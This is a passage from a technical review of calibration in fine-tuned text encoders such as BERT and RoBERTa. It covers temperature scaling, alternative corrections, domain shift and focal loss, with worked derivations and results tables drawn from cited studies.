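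Size can't explain all of the rise in ECE, because Stekel trained the smaller encoders partly to match the probabilities of larger ones. These targets are softer than plain labels and may have kept the smaller models' confidence down. Still, the results count against the idea that a larger encoder will be better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks just because it is more accurate.

A radiology study from the same year seems to find the opposite. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, trained four small BERT-style encoders to detect whether a report's conclusion contradicts its findings. They created the errors themselves, for instance by swapping "left" and "right". The 4-layer encoder had an ECE of 0.165, while those with 6, 8 and 12 layers had ECEs between 0.027 and 0.033.

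Most of this difference probably comes from the smallest encoder's failure to learn the task. Its accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 94.6% to 95.9% for the others, and it caught only 11% of the left-right swaps. This failure hurt its calibration more because 74% of the test reports contained an error, while only about half of the fine-tuning reports did. An encoder that couldn't distinguish reports with errors from those without would learn to output about 0.5 for every report, giving it an ECE of 0.24 on the test set. The change in error rate would hardly affect an encoder that detected nearly all the errors.

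Increasing the encoder's size beyond 6 layers barely improved calibration, although the 12-layer encoder has six times as many parameters as the 6-layer one. Warr and colleagues prompted three instruction-tuned models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them for the calibration test. These models' ECEs ranged from 0.085 to 0.185.

### Separating size from data, accuracy and pre-training

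Comparisons between models of different sizes usually change other things too, such as the model's capacity relative to the amount of fine-tuning data. Researchers can test the effect of this ratio by keeping the model fixed and changing the amount of data. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on three tasks, using either all of the training data or a tenth of it.

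| Task | Accuracy, 10% of data | Accuracy, all data | ECE, 10% of data | ECE, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 94.0% | 97.4% | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| Film-review sentiment | 91.2% | 94.4% | 0.074 | 0.041 |
| Newsgroup topic | 76.6% | 86.0% | 0.114 | 0.095 |

ECE was higher with less data on every task. On film reviews, the model was wrong more often with about 700 labelled sentences than with 7,000. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.985 in both cases.

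Repeating the same data can have a similar effect on unfamiliar tasks. Stekel trained a 32-million-parameter encoder on 150,000 questions for either one pass or about three. The extra passes cut ECE from 0.123 to 0.040 on held-out questions from largely familiar sources. On a sample of unfamiliar tasks from System1-Arena, they raised accuracy from 40.6% to 42.4% but worsened the Brier score from 0.612 to 0.672.

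Fine-tuning may also reduce an encoder's existing calibration. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that RoBERTa-base was well calibrated at filling in hidden words before fine-tuning. The paper suggests that updating the whole network erases features that support this calibration.

Accuracy is easier to account for, because most studies report it beside ECE. Differences in accuracy explain much of BERT-base's advantage on MNLI and probably most of the gap in the radiology study. They can't explain the Pythia results on exam questions, where ECE fell while accuracy stayed near chance, or the results for Stekel's encoders, where both rose. Accuracy on the target text is therefore worth measuring first when choosing between two model sizes, but it doesn't replace measuring calibration.

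The amount of pre-training can affect calibration even when model size stays the same. Zhu and colleagues tracked a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through training. Its ECE on ordinary text fell early and then stayed low while accuracy kept improving. On exam questions, accuracy barely changed, but ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, when it rose, possibly because of over-fitting. If a larger model has also had more pre-training, either its size or the extra pre-training could therefore explain its better calibration.

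Extra layers may be useless without pre-training. When Warr and colleagues skipped pre-training, their 12-layer encoder flagged every report as containing an error. After pre-training to predict hidden words in only about 25,000 radiology reports, it caught 96.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the correct reports. They didn't report ECE for the version without pre-training, but the comparison shows that the larger encoders' good results depended on more than the number of layers.

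## How does temperature scaling work, and when does it fail?

Changing the encoder or its pre-training means training a model again. Temperature scaling works on a finished classifier. It divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax step:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same scaling factor to test whether forecasts of yes-or-no events were calibrated. Guo and colleagues made the method the standard correction for neural networks in 2017.

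### What the temperature changes

Suppose a classifier gives three labels the logits 4, 2 and 1.

| Temperature | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

A high temperature moves the probabilities towards equality, and a low one moves them towards certainty. The ratio of two probabilities is $e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}$, so a label whose logit is 2 higher than another's is 7.4 times as probable at $T=1$ and 2.7 times as probable at $T=2$. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so temperature scaling changes neither the chosen answer nor the accuracy.

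With two labels, temperature scaling also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC can't change, but with three or more labels both can change. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for one input and 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01 for another, so it is slightly more confident about the first. At $T=2$ the order reverses, with confidence of 0.46 on the first and 0.51 on the second, because two other labels have substantial probability for the first input and only one does for the second.

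Anyone who accepts answers above a fixed confidence will need a new threshold after scaling. In the example with logits 4, 2 and 1, the answer would pass a threshold of 0.8 before scaling but not at $T=2$. Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, note that scaling can greatly reduce the share of answers with confidence above 0.9 on SQuAD 2.0, where their models judge whether a passage answers a question.

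Temperature scaling doesn't require access to the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by $T$.

### Choosing the temperature

Practitioners usually choose the temperature that minimises cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. Training data would work poorly because networks often fit it almost perfectly.

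The mathematics is easier with $\beta = 1/T$. For example $i$, with correct label $y_i$, the loss is

$$\ell_i(\beta) = -\beta z_{i,y_i} + \ln \sum_k e^{\beta z_{ik}}.$$

The derivative of the first term is $-z_{i,y_i}$, and that of the second is $\sum_k p_{ik} z_{ik}$. The second is the expected logit, meaning the average of the logits weighted by the model's own probabilities. Setting the sum of the derivatives to zero gives the condition at the optimum:

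$$\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik} z_{ik} = \sum_i z_{i,y_i}$$

Temperature scaling chooses the temperature $T$ at which the model's expected logit, summed over the data, equals the sum of the correct labels' logits. The second sum doesn't depend on $T$. If the model is overconfident, the first sum is too large, and raising $T$ lowers it.

Suppose a network classifies 100 patients, each time giving its chosen label a logit of 4.4 and the other label a logit of 0. It is correct for about 90 of them, so the right side is 90 × 4.4 = 396. At $T=1$ the network's confidence is 0.988, so the left side is 100 × 0.988 × 4.4 ≈ 435. At $T=2$ its confidence is about 0.90, and the left side is also about 396.

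The second derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities. Variance can't be negative, so the loss is convex and any local minimum is also the global minimum. Guo and colleagues could find the best temperature in about ten steps, or a fraction of a second.

Temperature scaling is dangerous when the model gets every held-out example right, because the loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, and scaling pushes all confidences towards 1. This can easily happen with a small sample. For example, a model with 98% accuracy has a 55% chance of getting all of 30 examples right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either allowing only temperatures of at least 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence, or adding a small penalty to the loss.

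### Why the best temperature can leave a calibration error

In the example with 100 patients, the fitted temperature gives perfect calibration only because the network is equally confident about every patient. In general, the condition constrains only a single sum, so errors in some predictions can cancel errors in others.

Suppose a classifier with two labels makes two equally common kinds of prediction:

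| Gap between the logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

The classifier is underconfident by 0.089 on the first kind of input, where the logit gap is 1, and overconfident by 0.030 on the second, where the gap is 3. The condition for the best temperature weights each error by the logit gap. Since 1 × 0.089 is about the same as 3 × 0.030, the best temperature is already 1, and scaling leaves the ECE at 0.06. Mean confidence also remains below accuracy, at 0.84 compared with 0.87.

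Lowering the temperature to 0.66 would reduce the ECE to 0.033, the lowest any temperature can achieve here, but it would do so by making the second kind of prediction even more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro describe choosing $T$ instead so that mean confidence equals overall accuracy. This would still leave errors of opposite sign in the two groups.

One temperature can fully correct a model only if all its logits are too large, or too small, by the same factor. Networks often come close to this, perhaps because late training inflates all the logits. When Guo and colleagues gave each label its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. But according to Mattei and Loureiro, the ideal correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases, and it remains an open question why a single number works so well.

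Their paper also shows that, for any single input, a higher temperature raises entropy and most other reasonable measures of uncertainty. Of all the distributions with the same entropy, the scaled one is the closest to the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average probability over many inputs is less predictable. Suppose a classifier gives 80% of reviews a 0.60 probability of being positive and the rest 0.01, for an average of 0.48. At $T=2$, every review's probability moves towards 0.5, but the average falls to 0.46. Scaling could therefore worsen an estimate of the share of positive reviews based on these probabilities.

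### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and vector scaling

Other corrections also use held-out data but fit more than one number. For two labels, Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. The added number lets it correct a model that predicts one label too often. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

Isotonic regression adjusts confidences with a step function that never decreases, instead of a formula. Suppose equal numbers of predictions have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their accuracies are 0.55, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.85. Accuracy falls from the second group to the third, so the method merges them and gives both a confidence of 0.725, their average accuracy. With more than two labels, the usual version fits a step function for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1.

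Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to many labels by fitting a multiplier and an added number for each. Matrix scaling also makes each adjusted logit depend on all the original ones. For 100 labels, temperature scaling fits one number, vector scaling 200 and matrix scaling 10,100. Guo and colleagues fitted each method on 5,000 photographs from a set with 100 categories. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013, and vector scaling did equally well. Isotonic regression cut it to 0.050, while matrix scaling overfitted and raised it to 0.255.

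Methods more flexible than temperature scaling can change the model's chosen answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never does, so a more flexible method with the same guarantee must be nonlinear.

The evidence for temperature scaling is weaker on text. In Guo and colleagues' tests of four text classifiers, isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on the two sentiment tasks and a higher one on the two topic tasks. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) compared seven corrections on 75 image and text models. Each cell in the table gives the average rank on the paper's three text datasets by ECE, then by cross-entropy, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst).

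| Correction | Newsgroup topic | Reuters news topic | Yelp rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 / 6.7 | 6.9 / 4.1 | 7.9 / 7.6 |
| Temperature | 6.9 / 3.3 | 4.8 / 2.1 | 6.0 / 4.9 |
| Vector | 4.4 / 3.2 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 4.8 / 3.2 |
| Matrix | 4.9 / 5.3 | 5.1 / 6.7 | 3.7 / 1.5 |
| Isotonic, label by label | 3.9 / 7.3 | 6.3 / 8.0 | 3.4 / 5.2 |

Vector scaling ranked above temperature scaling by ECE on all three datasets. Isotonic regression did well by ECE on two of them but poorly by cross-entropy, probably because it can give a label a probability close to 0, which makes cross-entropy very large when that label is correct. Matrix scaling did best on Yelp, which has few labels and many examples of each. Two new isotonic methods from Arad and Rosset, which take the final rescaling into account, had the best ECE ranks on all three datasets.

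Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and many of these text models were much simpler than a pre-trained encoder. Arad and Rosset found that results for BERT-based models tended to vary less between corrections. Temperature scaling is therefore a reasonable first choice for a fine-tuned encoder, and vector scaling is worth trying if each label has enough held-out examples.

### Dropout, ensembles and a variational layer

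Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with three methods that average several predictions for the same input.

Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step. Developers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so the network gives a slightly different output each time, and averages the outputs. An ensemble averages the outputs of separately fine-tuned models. A variational last layer replaces each fixed weight of the classifier with a probability distribution, draws new weights for each pass and averages the results.

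| Method | Extra training | Extra work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fit one number | Divide the logits |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | Ten passes through the network |
| Ensemble | Fine-tune five models instead of one | Run five models instead of one |
| Variational last layer | Learn a distribution for each classifier weight | Fifty passes through the classifier |

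Averaging reduces confidence only where the predictions differ. If five models all give "healthy" a probability of 0.95, so does the ensemble. If one of them gives 0.05 instead, the average drops to 0.77. The ensemble's confidence therefore falls when the models disagree about a patient, but stays high when they all make the same confident mistake.

Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout and then the ensemble. The variational layer made calibration worse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such a layer can't capture uncertainty well if developers add it only for fine-tuning. On the out-of-domain continuation questions, both dropout and the variational layer reduced mistakes by producing sharper probabilities, but they were usually overconfident. The ensemble also made fewer mistakes than a single model, while temperature scaling can't reduce mistakes at all.

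The weak result for ensembles was surprising because earlier work had found them very effective for networks trained from scratch. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the five models are too similar because they all start from the same pre-trained checkpoint. Other researchers describe the same problem. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists only three sources of variety between fine-tuning runs of BERT (the new classifier's starting weights, the order of the examples and dropout during training) and notes that fine-tuned weights tend to stay close to the pre-trained ones. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) likewise notes that models with a shared starting point tend to end up in the same region of the loss landscape.

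Kim and colleagues, however, found that an ensemble of RoBERTa models had a lower ECE than Monte Carlo dropout on all three of their tasks, both with the full training data and with a tenth of it. On film reviews, the ECE was 0.074 for a single model, 0.068 for dropout and 0.049 for the ensemble with a tenth of the data, and 0.041, 0.036 and 0.031 with all of it. On every task, the ensemble's advantage over a single model shrank with more data. Kim and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, so their results cast doubt on the 2022 study's ranking of dropout above ensembles, but not on its ranking of temperature scaling first.

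Hossain and colleagues tested all four methods on BERT-base in 2026. The table shows ECE with 15 bins.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Inference | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.089 |
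| Variational last layer | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.136 | 0.117 |

This supports the first and last places in the 2022 ranking, although the variational layer helped on SQuAD 2.0. Dropout and the ensemble were tied, but dropout depended heavily on its settings. Two other versions had average ECEs of 0.101 and 0.116, and the second was worse than no correction.

One method, SNGP, beat temperature scaling, with an average ECE of 0.010. It replaces the classifier with one designed to be less certain far from the training data, but Hossain and colleagues caution that its calibration can be sensitive to implementation details. Their own method uses dropout to find unstable words and gives them less influence inside the network. Its ECE was 0.096 on its own and 0.038 with temperature scaling, which was no better than temperature scaling alone. It also took about 23 times as long as an ordinary prediction,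 whereas temperature scaling added less than a millisecond per batch.

### When the text comes from another domain

A temperature fitted in-domain corrects the overconfidence that a model shows in-domain, but the model may need a different correction on other text. To measure how much the corrections can differ, Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature on in-domain examples, applied it to both in-domain and out-of-domain test data, and also searched for the ideal temperature on each out-of-domain set. The models in the table were trained with cross-entropy.

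| Training → out-of-domain data | Encoder | ECE in-domain, before → after | ECE out-of-domain, before → after | Ideal $T$ in-domain | Ideal $T$ out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 0.025 → 0.011 | 0.070 → 0.036 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| SNLI → MNLI | RoBERTa | 0.019 → 0.008 | 0.036 → 0.015 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 0.027 → 0.010 | 0.085 → 0.072 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
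| QQP → TwitterPPDB | RoBERTa | 0.023 → 0.009 | 0.096 → 0.079 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 0.025 → 0.009 | 0.126 → 0.128 | 0.99 | 3.61 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 0.018 → 0.008 | 0.119 → 0.112 | 1.10 | 2.77 |

Temperature scaling cut the in-domain ECE by more than half every time. Out of domain, it worked well only on MNLI, where the ideal temperature was close to the in-domain one. On HellaSWAG, where BERT answered only 34% of questions correctly, the ideal temperature was 3.61, but the one applied was 0.99. If BERT gives one of four continuations a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest evenly, a temperature of 0.99 leaves its confidence at 0.90, while 3.61 would lower it to 0.45.

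BERT's in-domain ECE on SWAG fell from 0.025 to 0.009 after temperature scaling, but the listed temperature of 0.99 can't explain the drop. With four options, that temperature can't change any confidence by more than about 0.004. The ECEs are averages over five fine-tuning runs, and the listed temperature may not describe all of them.

Desai and Durrett's results appear to conflict with those of Xiao and colleagues (2022), who found that corrections reduced ECE more out of domain than in-domain. This is partly because Xiao and colleagues report the absolute change, and there is usually more error to remove out of domain. For Desai and Durrett's BERT model trained on SNLI, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 0.014 in-domain (55% of the original error) and by 0.034 on MNLI (49%). The absolute reduction was larger out of domain in three of their six comparisons.

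Hossain and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained BERT on some genres of MNLI and tested it on both those genres and others. Scaling reduced ECE from 0.081 to 0.015 in-domain and from 0.056 to 0.021 out-of-domain, so this time the larger reduction was in-domain, where ECE had started higher.

How well a temperature carries over also depends on the kind of shift. Only one of the three shifts in the 2022 study, from SWAG to HellaSWAG, was hard, so a temperature fitted in-domain had a good chance of suiting the new text in the other two. If scaling helped on HellaSWAG in that study, the models may have been more overconfident in-domain than Desai and Durrett's BERT. They would then have received a higher temperature, closer to the right one for HellaSWAG. This is only a guess without the fitted temperatures from 2022.

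More flexible corrections don't solve the problem, because they are fitted to the same in-domain data. *Baszta* (2026) tests a Polish safety classifier that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of several categories of harmful text. On text from a new source, its macro F1 (an average across categories that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.18. Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on familiar text raised it only to 0.22, while choosing thresholds with labels from the new source raised it to 0.60. Temperature scaling could not have changed any of these decisions at a threshold of 0.5. The result shows that an in-domain correction can fit new text badly, although F1 doesn't measure calibration.

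The remedy is to fit the temperature on labelled examples from the new source, and a few hundred may be enough. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) used 625 Reddit posts and 286 Twitter posts to recalibrate classifiers for those platforms. Further training on labelled examples did much more than recalibration to restore the classifiers' ability to tell the categories apart, but the paper recommends temperature scaling where retraining would be too expensive.

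### When people disagree about the answer

Temperature scaling normally treats one label per example as the truth, but in natural language inference, people often disagree about the right label. If 60 of 100 people say that one sentence follows from another, the majority label is "follows", and cross-entropy on that label is lower when a model gives it a probability of 0.95 than when it gives it 0.6.

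*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) tested the method on ChaosNLI, a collection of ambiguous examples from SNLI and MNLI with 100 human judgements each. For each of three BERT-type encoders, Dogah fitted one temperature on a validation set with a single label per example, and a second on half of ChaosNLI by minimising the Brier score against the full spread of human answers. The second temperature was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the first. On the other half of the SNLI examples, it improved BERT-base's Brier score from 0.206 to 0.156. For image classifiers, where people rarely disagreed about the labels, the improvement was at most 0.003.

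Disagreement is probably not the only cause. ChaosNLI deliberately collects ambiguous examples, so the first temperature was also applied to harder data than it was fitted on. On the MNLI examples, where BERT-base was right only 53% of the time, the second temperature also cut its ECE against the majority labels, from 0.204 to 0.054, so the model had been overconfident by either standard.

The two standards conflict in one case, that of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The second temperature improved its Brier score against human answers on the SNLI examples from 0.184 to 0.140, but raised its ECE against majority labels from 0.091 to 0.130. Confidence that matches the share of people who would agree with an answer is then too low as a forecast of whether the answer matches the majority. Anyone fitting a temperature on such a task has to decide whether confidence should mean the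 share of people who agree or the chance of matching the majority. Matching the share who agree requires several judgements for each calibration example, but no retraining.

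## Does focal loss produce better-calibrated models?

Temperature scaling lowers a model's confidence after training has made it too high. Changing the loss could prevent some of that overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with five losses and recommended focal loss, a modified form of cross-entropy.

### How focal loss works

Write $p$ for the probability that a model gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, and focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as $p$ grows:

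$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^\gamma \ln p$$

The number $\gamma$ controls how fast the factor shrinks, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. Focal loss was already used to detect objects in photographs when *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* proposed using it to improve calibration. Xiao and colleagues took their settings from that paper, with $\gamma = 5$ when $p$ is below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise.

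| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.360 | 1.35 |

The last column matters most, because training follows the slope of the loss. For a fixed $\gamma$, the gradient of focal loss equals the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by

$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p (1-p)^{\gamma-1} \ln p.$$

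When the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, focal loss pushes that probability up harder than cross-entropy does. At 0.9, focal loss barely pushes at all, while cross-entropy would keep pushing and inflating the logits. In one image classifier, the last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss, but later in training they were larger with cross-entropy, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

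A very high $\gamma$ can stop training too early. With $\gamma = 7$, the gradient at $p = 0.5$ is only 5% of the cross-entropy gradient, so the network may stop learning while its predictions are still split between two labels.

### The entropy bound

The same paper gives a mathematical argument that focal loss favours less certain predictions. When $\gamma$ is at least 1, Bernoulli's inequality gives $(1-p)^\gamma \geq 1 - \gamma p$. Multiplying both sides by $-\ln p$, which is never negative, gives

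$$-(1-p)^\gamma \ln p \;\geq\; -\ln p + \gamma p \ln p.$$

The entropy of the whole prediction is $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It contains the term $-p \ln p$ for the correct label and a similar term for every other label, none of them negative. So $-p \ln p$ is at most $H$, and

$$\text{FL} \;\geq\; \text{cross-entropy} - \gamma H.$$

Entropy is highest when all labels have the same probability. The right side therefore falls when the prediction becomes more accurate or less certain, and the paper concludes that focal loss adds a reward for uncertainty to ordinary training.

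The bound is too loose to support this conclusion on its own. With two labels, $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 3$, the right side of the bound is −0.87, while the focal loss is 0.0001 and can never be negative. Lowering a bound that is so far below the loss does not necessarily lower the loss. On a single labelled example, focal loss is also lowest at $p = 1$, where the entropy is zero.

One of the paper's experiments has a similar weakness. It fits a logistic regression to 4,000 points after flipping a tenth of the labels. With cross-entropy, the model made almost all of its mistakes with confidence above 0.9, and with focal loss it was much less confident in them. But if a tenth of the test labels are also flipped, a confidence of about 0.9 is right for most points, including the ones the model gets wrong. The experiment shows that focal loss lowers confidence, but may also make it less accurate.

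### Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule

The effect of focal loss is easier to see on a group of examples that the network can't tell apart. Suppose that 80% of the patients in such a group are healthy and that the network gives each of them a probability $p$ of being healthy. With $\gamma = 3$, the expected focal loss is

$$L(p) = -0.8\,(1-p)^3 \ln p \;-\; 0.2\,p^3 \ln(1-p).$$

An output of 0.80, the true probability, gives a loss of 0.166. An output of 0.5 gives 0.087, so a network would do better to give no information at all. To find the minimum, set the derivative to zero. The slope of focal loss at $p$ is $-g(p)/p$, so the condition is

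$$0.8\,\frac{g(p)}{p} = 0.2\,\frac{g(1-p)}{1-p}.$$

When the true probability is 0.80, binary focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest if the model outputs about 0.59, where the expected loss is 0.066. The minimum satisfies $0.8\,g(p)/p = 0.2\,g(1-p)/(1-p)$, where $g(p) = (1-p)^3 - 3p(1-p)^2 \ln p$. At $p = 0.5945$, $g(p)$ is 0.219 and $g(1-p)$ is 0.598, so both sides equal 0.295. When the true probability is 0.90, the best output is about 0.65.

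Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss is not a strictly proper scoring rule for any $\gamma$ above 0. The output that minimises it still ranks the labels correctly, so focal loss can lead to the most accurate classifier possible. But when the top label's probability in that output is between 0.5 and 1, it is too low. With many labels and a small $\gamma$, the top label's probability can also be too high when no label is likely.

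They also derived a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the ideal outputs. It turns 0.59 back into 0.80, needs no held-out data, and never changes the chosen label. In their tests on image classifiers, the formula greatly improved calibration on photographs of house numbers but worsened it on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs in ten categories. They suggest that the networks overfitted CIFAR-10 and so never reached the ideal outputs the formula assumes.

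### When the two errors cancel

Overfitting raises a network's confidence and focal loss lowers it, so the two effects can cancel with the right $\gamma$. Networks that overfit more should need a higher $\gamma$. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10. Of the values they tried, from 0 to 3, the best was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. When they trained the 110-layer network on only a tenth of the data, the best value was 3. In further tests, focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on most of 30 datasets.

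Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain the cancellation in terms of temperature. They prove that training with focal loss is equivalent to sharpening the network's output with a fixed formula and then applying a proper loss to the result. With two labels, the sharpening is almost the same as temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For $\gamma = 3$, the same temperature of 0.276 raises a probability of 0.5945 to 0.80 and one of 0.647 to 0.90.

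Focal loss sharpens probabilities only during the loss calculation, which would by itself leave the probabilities users see too soft. Komisarenko and Kull estimate that common values of $\gamma$ correspond to sharpening temperatures of 0.4 to 0.5, while an overfitted network typically needs a temperature of 2 to 2.5. Their product is about 1, so the network needs little further correction.

This also suggests a rough way to predict when focal loss will overcorrect. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* tested two text classifiers, neither a pre-trained encoder. The table shows ECE, computed with 15 bins, before and after temperature scaling.

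| Task | Loss | ECE before | Fitted temperature | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Cross-entropy | 0.074 | 1.8 | 0.026 |
| Film-review sentiment | Focal, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.161 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Film-review sentiment | Focal, $\gamma = 5$ or 3 | 0.092 | 0.7 | 0.018 |
| Newsgroup topic | Cross-entropy | 0.179 | 3.4 | 0.024 |
| Newsgroup topic | Focal, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.087 | 1.5 | 0.035 |
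| Newsgroup topic | Focal, $\gamma = 5$ or 3 | 0.069 | 1.5 | 0.022 |

The sentiment task has two labels, and the network trained with cross-entropy needed a temperature of 1.8. Multiplying this by 0.276 gives a predicted temperature of 0.50 for focal loss with $\gamma = 3$, and the fitted value was 0.5. Focal loss made the network so underconfident that its ECE more than doubled. On the newsgroups task, where the cross-entropy network was far more overconfident, focal loss cut ECE by more than half.

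Fine-tuned encoders are often closer to the sentiment network. In Desai and Durrett's tests, BERT and RoBERTa needed in-domain temperatures between 0.99 and 1.39. With three labels, Komisarenko and Kull's approximation gives a sharpening temperature of 0.35 for $\gamma = 3$. An encoder that needs a temperature of 1.2 after training with cross-entropy would need about 0.42 after training with focal loss, so it would be severely underconfident. This estimate is crude because focal loss could also change how much the encoder overfits.

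Temperature scaling can correct underconfidence too, as long as the search includes temperatures below 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest allowing only temperatures of at least 1 as a safeguard when the calibration set is small, but this would prevent the correction.

Komisarenko and Kull also measured whether focal loss still helps after temperature scaling. They trained the same image network with different losses on three photo datasets, five times each. The table gives ECE after scaling, with the fitted temperature in brackets.

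| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.010 (1.72) | 0.030 (1.45) | 0.056 (1.40) |
| Focal, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.011 (1.13) | 0.017 (1.15) | 0.033 (1.20) |
| Focal, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.015 (0.77) | 0.013 (0.91) | 0.022 (0.98) |
| Focal, $\gamma = 7$ | 0.007 (0.44) | 0.018 (0.65) | 0.010 (0.85) |

Focal loss clearly improved calibration on the photographs in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, in a way that a single fitted temperature couldn't. On CIFAR-10, only $\gamma = 7$ beat cross-entropy, and it reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. In every column the fitted temperature falls as $\gamma$ rises, as the theory predicts.

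### The five losses in the 2022 study

Xiao and colleagues compared focal loss with cross-entropy and three other losses:

- Brier loss uses the Brier score as the training loss.
- Label smoothing gives the wrong labels a little of the target probability, here with a smoothing factor of 0.1.
- Maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) is a penalty added to cross-entropy. ECE is hard to minimise directly because its bins have sharp edges. MMCE instead uses a kernel, a smooth weighting that compares predictions with similar confidence.

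Focal loss, label smoothing and MMCE gave lower ECEs than cross-entropy and Brier loss. ECE usually rises out of domain, and it did with focal loss, MMCE and cross-entropy, but it fell with label smoothing and Brier loss. Xiao and colleagues preferred focal loss because its ECE was competitively low on all three tasks in both settings, and because it had the lowest FAR95, a measure of how well low confidence identifies unfamiliar text.

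FAR95 depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering them all in the same way would leave it unchanged. Since FAR95 did change, focal loss must have changed which texts the models were least sure about. ECE, by contrast, could have improved simply because the models became less confident overall.

The comparison covers only BERT-base, which had the most to gain because it was the worst calibrated of the five base encoders in-domain. Xiao and colleagues also used the $\gamma$ schedule without adjusting it to their tasks. If the temperature argument is right, their cross-entropy models must have been considerably more overconfident than Desai and Durrett's for such a strong correction to help. This is plausible, since Hossain and colleagues' in-domain ECE for BERT-base on inference was over three times Desai and Durrett's on a similar task.

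The more serious gap is that the paper recommends both focal loss and temperature scaling but doesn't report results for the two combined. The 2022 results therefore don't show which loss gives the lower ECE after temperature scaling, which is what a user who plans to fit a temperature anyway needs to know.

### Label smoothing helps mainly out of domain

Desai and Durrett tested label smoothing with and without temperature scaling. They gave the correct label a target of 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 among the other labels. The table shows ECE before temperature scaling.

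| Test data | BERT, cross-entropy | BERT, smoothing | RoBERTa, cross-entropy | RoBERTa, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
| QQP (in-domain) | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.061 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| MNLI | 0.070 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
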